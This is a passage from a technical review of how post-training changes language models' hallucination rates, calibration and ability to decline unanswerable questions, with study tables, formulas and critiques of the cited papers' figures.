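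| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Its base model | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full route reduces hallucination, while reinforcement learning alone and distillation increase it. GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only full-route model listed with its base model. Its gain of 2.7 points on TriviaQA is too large to be sampling noise, but its gain of 0.6 on SimpleQA could be noise. Both Qwen3-32B scores come from the same weights, so the difference between them measures the benefit of writing out reasoning before answering. The scores also don't separate refusals from false answers.

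The training questions probably explain why these models got worse after reinforcement learning alone, whereas Yang and colleagues reported gains. Yang and colleagues rewarded correct facts, while these models were trained on mathematics and similar tasks, where the reward does not favour recalling facts such as who founded a band. Some of the failures weren't false statements. In 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on TriviaQA, the model got stuck in a loop, in some cases until it reached its output limit without giving an answer. In another 4.3%, the final answer did not match the reasoning before it. Even if all those outputs would otherwise have been correct, they would account for only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

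Large-scale overwriting of facts is unlikely to have caused the rest of the loss. On average, DeepMath-Zero's weights changed from its base model's by less than 1/200 as much as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which scored higher than its base. The size of the update therefore doesn't predict the loss, though small changes to the wrong weights can still do damage.

Distillation produced mixed results on TriviaQA and mostly lower scores on SimpleQA. The worst case is Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 16 points on TriviaQA after training on R1's reasoning. Schulman warned about this situation, in which a small model imitates one that knows more. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers about medical codes from the distilled Qwen 32B model. In 80% of them, the model wrote words like "wait", as if to correct itself, but never really gave up its first guess.

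Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models and found more hallucination in the reasoning model of every pair. One of these reasoning models was R1, which Yao and colleagues had found more accurate than V3. The tests explain much of the disagreement. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, a Chinese-developed counterpart called HalluQA, and a task from HaluEval in which the model picks the correct one of two answers. None of these broadly tests producing facts from memory, so R1 could recall more facts than V3 and still repeat more misconceptions.

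All six comparison models are instruction-tuned, which is a particular problem for the distilled models. Li and Ng compare R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but DeepSeek made it from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, as Yao and colleagues' pairing shows. In the sycophancy study, Meta's instruction tuning raised that base model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by 17 points. A distilled model that never had this tuning could therefore score lower than the Instruct model without having become any less truthful than its base.

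Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. They suspect the reward, which depends only on the final answer. Their mathematical analysis shows that learning is noisy when correct answers are rare. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of the update relative to the square of its mean is

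(1 − p) / p

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 19 at p = 0.05. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no learning signal at all. This fits the failure on SimpleQA, but an absent signal leaves a model where it was, so it explains why errors persist better than why they increase.

As a remedy, Li and Ng propose scoring each sentence of the model's reasoning. A second model compares the sentence with supplied evidence and gives it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training can then discourage a false step even when the final answer is right. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better results in mathematics with this reward, but it requires evidence for every training question.

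## How post-training changes the model's confidence

Post-training can change both how many wrong answers a model gives and how confident it is in them. An error rate measures only the first, because it counts hesitant and certain wrong answers equally. A tuned model may make fewer errors than its base model and still be harder to rely on, because its remaining errors look just like its correct answers.

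### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers measure that confidence from different signals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model computes for its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can have calibrated token probabilities and still state badly calibrated percentages, and people who use a chatbot see only its words.

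Most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 questions, and each model has only two confidence levels.

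| Model | Confidence | Questions | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 points |
| Base | 30% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0 points |
| Tuned | 95% | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 points |
| Tuned | 50% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 20 points |

The base model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, while the tuned model's is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20. The tuned model makes fewer errors than the base model, 34 against 40, but it makes 20 of them with 95% confidence, whereas the base model makes only five at its higher confidence level.

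A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful for finding its errors. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence and got 60% of them right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than random and 100% is perfect separation.

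### Why next-token training favours calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain calibration as a by-product of minimising loss. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a set of yes-or-no questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to answers that are correct 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its average log loss on whether the answers are correct from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should correct an error this simple, so a well-trained base model should have few such mismatches left between confidence and accuracy.

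Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated in its most likely answers exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence in them would lower its loss. The rest is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining finds any adjustment the network can easily learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

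A reward has a different effect. On the same questions, let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability p, its average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns the most by always giving the same answer, and then it has 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens this pressure without removing it. In the ideal solution for preference training, the reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(0.2/β). A calibrated starting model has odds of 60 to 40, and with β = 0.1 training raises its confidence to about 92%. Its preferred answer is still right 60% of the time.

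*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about DPO. For one response pair, the DPO loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred response and the rejected one. The loss always falls as Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. But in practice the loss falls more slowly as the gap widens, developers stop after a limited number of steps, and contradictory pairs push the model in opposite directions. The argument also concerns whole responses, so it does not prove that confidence in false facts must rise.

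SFT keeps the next-token loss, so the argument for expecting calibration also applies to it, but only for questions like those in the fine-tuning data. The loss must also be low on examples the model did not train on. Nakkiran and colleagues note that image classifiers often become overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new data has started to rise. Several passes over a small SFT dataset could make a language model overconfident in the same way.

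### Why calibrated models still make errors

Calibration doesn't limit how many errors a model makes. Suppose a base model has no information about a minor composer's birthday. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. No general pattern links a name to a birthday, so the model can't work out the date from other facts. It is also unlikely to leave the date out, because the biographies in its training text state one.

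The way a model picks its answer adds further errors. Suppose it gives three candidate answers calibrated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If it always gives the likeliest, it is right half the time. If it draws an answer at random from those probabilities, it is right with a chance of

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that later training and grading preserve such guesses because most benchmarks, like a reward with no penalty for errors, encourage guessing. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore have little incentive to remove them. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise confident errors more heavily than admissions of ignorance.

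Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this argument in explaining why post-training harms calibration. But alone it explains only why a model answers, since a model could guess the composer's birthday and still give the date a probability of 1 in 365. Explaining why the model's confidence rises also requires the tendency of rewards to concentrate probability on a single answer.

### From multiple choice to free answers

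Interest in whether language models can recognise their own errors grew after *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true, and used the probability the models gave to "true" as their confidence, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026). Calibration improved considerably when the prompt included more examples.

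OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, and later papers cite it as evidence that RLHF harms calibration even where accuracy improves. Most developers have not published comparable results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence on current models therefore comes mostly from open ones.

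In a multiple-choice test, the probability the model assigns to a letter is its confidence in that answer. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, using another language model where text matching was not enough. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 samples name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 70%.

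One study tested more than 650 combinations of model, prompt style and dataset, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, and every prompt contained five worked examples. When base models answered in a few words or one sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, even on SimpleQA, where small open models get most answers wrong. Models below a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, so a model doesn't need to know many facts to have realistic confidence in its answers.

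Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To see which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result because only DPO departs from the next-token loss. However, the comparison covers only one model family and one training recipe, and other SFT data might do more harm.

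Base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only a weak plurality of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong ones, the model has 60% confidence in a correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected calibration to fail here, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the steps.

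They tested this explanation by training a small set of added weights to predict the distribution of a base model's final answers from the question alone. Across Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and three styles of answer, calibration was better where this prediction was easier. The underconfidence seems to be specific to mathematics, since no combination of model type and answer style was mostly underconfident on TriviaQA or SimpleQA.

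### Higher accuracy with worse calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured accuracy and calibration on MMLU for six pairs of base and tuned models. It tested the tuned models with both the base model's plain prompt and a chat template. The accuracy figures below come from the plain prompt, and ECE is in percentage points.

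| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

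On this test, every tuned model made fewer errors than its base model but was worse calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. With the prompt unchanged, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and using the chat template added another 2.7.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. In the chat format its ECE was 42.1 points and its error rate 41.9%. Those two numbers would be about equal if the model put nearly all its probability on one letter for every question, including the ones it got wrong. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe ECE as covering all four options, but a value this high is only possible if it covers the chosen answer alone.)

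A standard correction called temperature scaling shows that calibration can change while every answer stays the same. It divides the model's raw scores z by a number τ before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps the options in the same order. Developers usually choose τ using a set of questions whose answers they know. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the τ that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both models prefer the same answer. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer, so it can't be used to choose τ.

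On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points without changing the model's answers. Temperature scaling, which used known correct answers, reached 9.8 points. The base model's confidence was evidently realistic enough to correct the tuned model's.

Post-training can make a model's uncertainty less useful for identifying wrong answers, and rescaling its confidence does not necessarily fix this. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models, measuring uncertainty by the spread of 12 sampled answers. The chat model's uncertainty still helped to identify errors, but less well than the base model's. AUROC was 87.5% for the base model and 79.2% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 77.8% and 68.1% on Natural Questions.

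### Confident errors at each training stage

Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through the public Tülu 3 checkpoints. They asked each version 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and took its most probable answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, they defined confidence as the geometric mean

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

and called an answer confident if this was at least 95%. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions. The last is a calculation from those two, and gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

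| Checkpoint | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors and confident correct answers both became more common at every stage. High confidence also became a weaker sign of correctness, since a confident answer from the final model was about three times as likely to be wrong as one from the base model (last column). The increase in confident errors alone would not show this, because the model could have become more confident in everything.

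A three-token answer can meet the 95% threshold with a total probability of only 86%, because the threshold applies to the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An error share of 13% among confident answers therefore doesn't prove that the final model is miscalibrated, although the rise from 4% still needs an explanation. Longer answers may have contributed to the rise. Huang and colleagues' table gives about 2.5 tokens for the base model and 3.0 to 3.5 for the later checkpoints, although they describe answer length as constant. Once a model has begun a name, it can often complete it with near certainty, and each such extra token raises the geometric mean.

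Huang and colleagues also tracked Mistral-7B, whose confident errors fell from 0.84% of questions to 0.06% after SFT, then rose to 2.99% after DPO. They attribute the fall to the SFT model's habit of answering in sentences, which include less predictable words such as "official". When a model answers in sentences, the measure reflects its confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. However, the DPO model's answers were about three times as long as the SFT model's, so length cannot explain both changes.

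The paper's comparison of released models has more serious problems. In the main table, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gets 55.3% of all the questions right and the tuned version 45.6%. In an appendix, the base model gets 32.1% on PopQA and 48.6% on TriviaQA, and the tuned model gets 42.8% and 62.1%. Tuning lowers accuracy in one table and raises it in the other. The base model's figures can't all be right, because its combined accuracy must lie between its accuracies on the two parts, and 55.3% is higher than both.

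The paper's counts of confident errors also conflict. The same Llama base model has 38, 23 and 63 confident errors in three different tables. For Qwen3 8B, tuning multiplies confident errors by 35 in one table and by 10 in another. These figures are too inconsistent to support the paper's headline claim that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35.

The direction of the change is more credible than its size, because Nakkiran and colleagues also found that DPO harmed calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration in all six of their tuned models. None of the other studies isolates the RLVR step, so the rise from 2.79% to 3.83% needs independent confirmation.

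Huang and colleagues also tested their explanation of DPO by capping the gap between preferred and rejected responses. After one pass through the preference data, standard DPO produced 1,630 confident errors and the capped version produced 1,591. After eight passes, standard DPO produced 2,409 and the capped version 1,559, and the capped version was also more accurate. If these counts are sound, capping the gap helps mainly when training is prolonged.

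### Confidence in the model's own answers

Most users cannot see token probabilities and can only ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each of a question's four options in three ways. They computed the probability of "true" when the model judged an answer, asked for a percentage, and asked for a phrase between "very low" and "very high". By all three methods, all six tuned models in the chat format were worse calibrated than their base models. But the base models were often poorly calibrated too, with errors of 17 to 52 points when they were asked for percentages.

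In the next test, the same answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn.

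Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. In the main experiment, though, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one after another, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore comes from how the conversation presents the answer. Wording may add to it, since the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

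The gap also appeared on questions without listed options and in GPT-5.2, a commercial model, where it ranged from 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This usually improved calibration and required no training.

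### Restoring calibration with supervised fine-tuning

If next-token training favours calibration, more of it might correct overconfidence caused by reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data from seven tasks. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows the results on TriviaQA without supporting documents.

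| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 54.2% | 25.5 | 82.9% |
| After SFT | 52.5% | 5.0 | 90.8% |
| After GRPO | 54.4% | 19.1 | 86.9% |
| After DPO | 53.3% | 17.2 | 85.1% |

After SFT, the model made slightly more errors, but its confidence distinguished them from correct answers much better. SFT lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.3 points to 3.4, averaged over all seven tasks.

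Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered average ECE, to 13.5 and 11.7 points. Only DPO lowered average AUROC, from 80.6% to 78.5%. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence. On TriviaQA, however, DPO reduced ECE by eight points even though accuracy fell. All three runs began with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so they don't show what GRPO or DPO would do to a calibrated base model.

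SFT's success here also depends on its data. The training set covered the same seven tasks as the test and included the question of whether an answer was correct, so the model practised the judgement that the test measured. Ordinary SFT on answers written by people does not provide this practice, and in the Tülu 3 checkpoints it was followed by more confident errors.

Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to retrieve documents. Xie and colleagues let the model retrieve documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased retrieval only from 25% of questions to 31%, because its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1. For the SFT version, the same change increased retrieval from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 70%, the SFT model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and gained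 18.8 points of accuracy, almost as much as the 19.8 points it gained by retrieving them for every question.

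## Training a model to decline questions it cannot answer

A model whose confidence tracked its accuracy could use that confidence to decide which questions to answer. Base models seldom do this, because answers usually follow the questions in their training text.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) tested three early open base models on unanswerable questions, such as how long a Leogoteo, an animal that doesn't exist, lives in the wild. Although the prompt allowed refusal, the models refused only 2% to 28% of these questions. After ordinary SFT on questions and answers, two models refused even less often and the third somewhat more often. After training designed to teach refusal, all three refused between 87% and 99% of the questions.

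Base models can decline questions when the prompt includes worked examples of declining, as in Khalil and Mourad, but post-training teaches a model to decline routinely without examples.

### Building the training data

Zhang and colleagues first have the base model answer every training question once. If the answer matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set; otherwise, it goes into an "uncertain" set. In the simplest version, they replace the answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is impossible to know" and leave those in the certain set unchanged. They then fine-tune the model on both sets for one epoch with the usual next-token loss.

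Their preferred version keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. This trains the model on facts it may not know, but Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that one epoch of such training does little harm.

A third version needs no reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute the entropy of its answers,

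u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer a. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "unsure". Because that share is fixed, a model that knew 90% of the answers would still learn to doubt half of them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure. Meta took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answered the question several times without the passage, and graded each answer for correctness, using the passage as a reference, and for informativeness. When the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target. Meta said post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge.

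Repeated sampling tests knowledge better than the single attempt in R-Tuning. A fact that the model gets right half the time has a 50% chance of being put in R-Tuning's uncertain set, whereas Meta's method counts a fact as unknown only if the model fails consistently. But Meta's developers acknowledge that an answer can agree with the passage and still be false, because the pretraining data contain errors.

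*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends the approach to models that read retrieved documents. It uses R-Tuning and a variant that puts documents into the training prompts. The goal is for the model to refuse when it cannot answer even with the documents.

### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

Zhang and colleagues report how many questions their models answered and how accurate those answers were, so we can work out how many correct answers were lost through refusal training. The table gives approximate counts per 100 questions for the largest model, LLaMA-13B, with the simplest version of the method. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of.

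| Test questions | Base model: right / wrong | Ordinary SFT: right / wrong | Refusal training: right / wrong / declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 42 / 58 | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 34 / 66 | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 |
| MMLU, topics seen in training | 41 / 59 | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 |
| MMLU, new topics | 48 / 52 | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 / 52 |

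In the first row, refusal training produced 52 fewer wrong answers and only four fewer correct answers than the base model. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same questions, it produced 28 fewer of each, so ordinary SFT is the better choice there if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. In the other three rows, refusal training removed roughly two to three wrong answers for each correct answer it lost, again compared with ordinary SFT.

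The first row differs because ordinary SFT raised accuracy by 25 points on familiar topics. The model may have recovered facts that it failed to give at first, or learned which answers are common for each kind of question. Either way, a tuned model could answer many of the questions that the base model got wrong on its first attempt, but R-Tuning's labels trained the model to decline them.

The base model's score on the questions that the refusal-trained model answered shows how many correct answers were lost to refusals. The trained model declined about 17% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly on familiar ParaRel topics, and about 40% on new topics. It therefore still declined questions on new topics, but was worse at choosing which ones to decline.

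A model also needs some knowledge before it can learn which questions to decline. After refusal training, the smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, answered only 6% of the MMLU questions on familiar topics and got 22% of those right, no better than random guessing. The base model scored 21%, so declining was sensible, but the trained model did not pick out the few questions it could answer.

These counts are better evidence than the 87–99% refusal rates on unanswerable questions, which don't measure how often a model declines questions it can answer. Cleaning instruction data can also produce refusals as a by-product, as in Recall Rewrite, and reinforcement learning that gives no credit for declining can remove them.

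### A signal for unfamiliar names

To decline the right questions, a model needs an internal signal of familiarity. Kang and colleagues inferred such a signal from their model's selective refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one inside the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Google's Gemma 2.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

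x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ + b

Here dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is its strength at that moment, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the aⱼ at zero, so a direction often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for directions that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best directions worked for all four types of name. For example, a direction for known names was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

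To see whether the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model used these directions, they added a multiple of one to its internal state,

x_new = x + α d

and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100%. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals slightly, and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

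The additions were about twice as large as the internal state, so the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. A second experiment avoided this problem by altering the weights so that no part of the model could write the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model had evidently been relying on that direction. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

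The autoencoders came from the base model, so chat tuning seems to have attached a new response to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits in a Claude model describes a somewhat different mechanism, in which refusal is the default and recognizing a name switches it off. Gemma fits that description less well, since strengthening the "known" direction had little effect and removing the "unknown" direction had a large one.

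The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which weakened the route by which stored facts reach the answer. Dang and colleagues saw attention to names fall after SFT on unknown facts, but neither study tested whether the two effects have the same cause.

Chat models don't use all their internal information about which questions they can't answer. When asked directly whether it knew a given name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues also examined questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined. One internal direction, which is active in news text about undisclosed or unknown facts, separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 73%. Better training might have led the model to decline some of those questions.

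### What changes inside the model

If post-training mostly attaches new behaviour to existing knowledge, the parts of the network that recall facts should change little. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model pairs of statements, such as the true statement that Paris is in France and the false statement that Seattle is in France. They copied the model's internal state for the true statement into its processing of the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded where this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE".

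The resulting maps for base Llama and Llama Instruct had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. That figure somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because Du and colleagues first set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which makes maps with the same peaks look almost identical. The statements also concern simple matters such as cities and the sizes of numbers, so the result doesn't show whether a tuned model can still produce obscure facts, such as the area of a little-known lake.

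Du and colleagues also copied internal states between the base model and the tuned model. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Apparently, the tuned model could still use the old representations and had developed new ones that the base model could not use.

They found that the direction separating true from false statements was similar in base and tuned models, while the direction for refusal changed considerably. The refusal result concerns harmful requests, so it is not evidence about models saying "I don't know". They also examined "entropy neurons", which earlier work had linked to confidence. These neurons were largely the same before and after tuning, so they cannot explain why tuned models are more confident.

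Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They swapped the letters of two options in multiple-choice science questions and measured how much each head contributed to the model's switch to the new letter. The ten heads that contributed most had an average effect of 0.118 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.117 in the tuned version, where 1 would mean that a single head accounted for the whole switch.

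The heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt changed far more. The ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This matters for hallucination because a model can repeat a falsehood the user suggested even when it can still recall the right answer. At least one wrong suggestion changed Llama Instruct's answer on 32.8% of the questions it had reliably answered correctly.

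Chen and colleagues compared the two versions only on questions that both could answer, so the comparison excluded any facts that Llama lost in tuning. Neither study examined Gemma 3, the model in which Khalil and Mourad measured the largest losses of recall.

### Errors about familiar subjects

Recognising a name is a poor guide to whether a particular claim about its bearer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of error. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, simply because it is a plausible city. They call this an unassociated hallucination. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name often appears near the city's in the training text, so the answer draws on a real association, but he was born in Honolulu. This is an associated hallucination.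 (The paper makes a similar slip when it gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct completion. He taught there.)

To sort real errors into these kinds, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a base model, 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers also fall below it. The test yielded 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

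They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, and to keep its original answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On 200 new questions of each kind, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The model was therefore no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated errors than questions it had answered correctly, so the 28% reflects general caution more than any ability to spot such errors.

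Training directly on associated errors didn't solve the problem. The model then refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal state just before it answers. When the model knows little about a person, that state mostly reflects the wording of the question, so the states for unassociated errors resemble one another and the model can learn one rule for all of them. When the person is familiar, the state mostly reflects information about that person. The states then vary from person to person, and those behind associated errors overlap with those behind correct answers.

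The probability the model assigned to its answer separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 86%, but it separated them from associated errors no better than chance, at 49%. A classifier trained on the model's internal state did somewhat better on associated errors, at 69%.

We can use the refusal rates to estimate how this training would affect results on the full set of questions, assuming the model does not change the answers it still gives.

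| | Base model | After refusal training (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Declined | 0 | 7,480 |

Errors would fall by 73% and correct answers by 29.5%, while attempted accuracy would rise from 29% to 51%. Associated errors would grow from 16% of all errors to 43%. They are also concentrated on well-known people, making up 14% of all answers in the group with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% in the group with the fewest. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, because these errors are hard to detect from the model's internal state.

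## Explaining changes in error rates between model generations

Developers usually compare a new assistant with the one it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that Astra makes fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of comparison can't show whether post-training raised or lowered the error rate, because a new assistant may have a new base model as well as new post-training.

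### Splitting the change in two

Let B₁ and B₂ be the scores of the old and new base models on some test, and T₁ and T₂ the scores of the assistants made from them. The post-training effect in each generation is P = T − B, which is negative when the assistant scores lower than its base. Then

T₂ − T₁ = (B₂ − B₁) + (P₂ − P₁)

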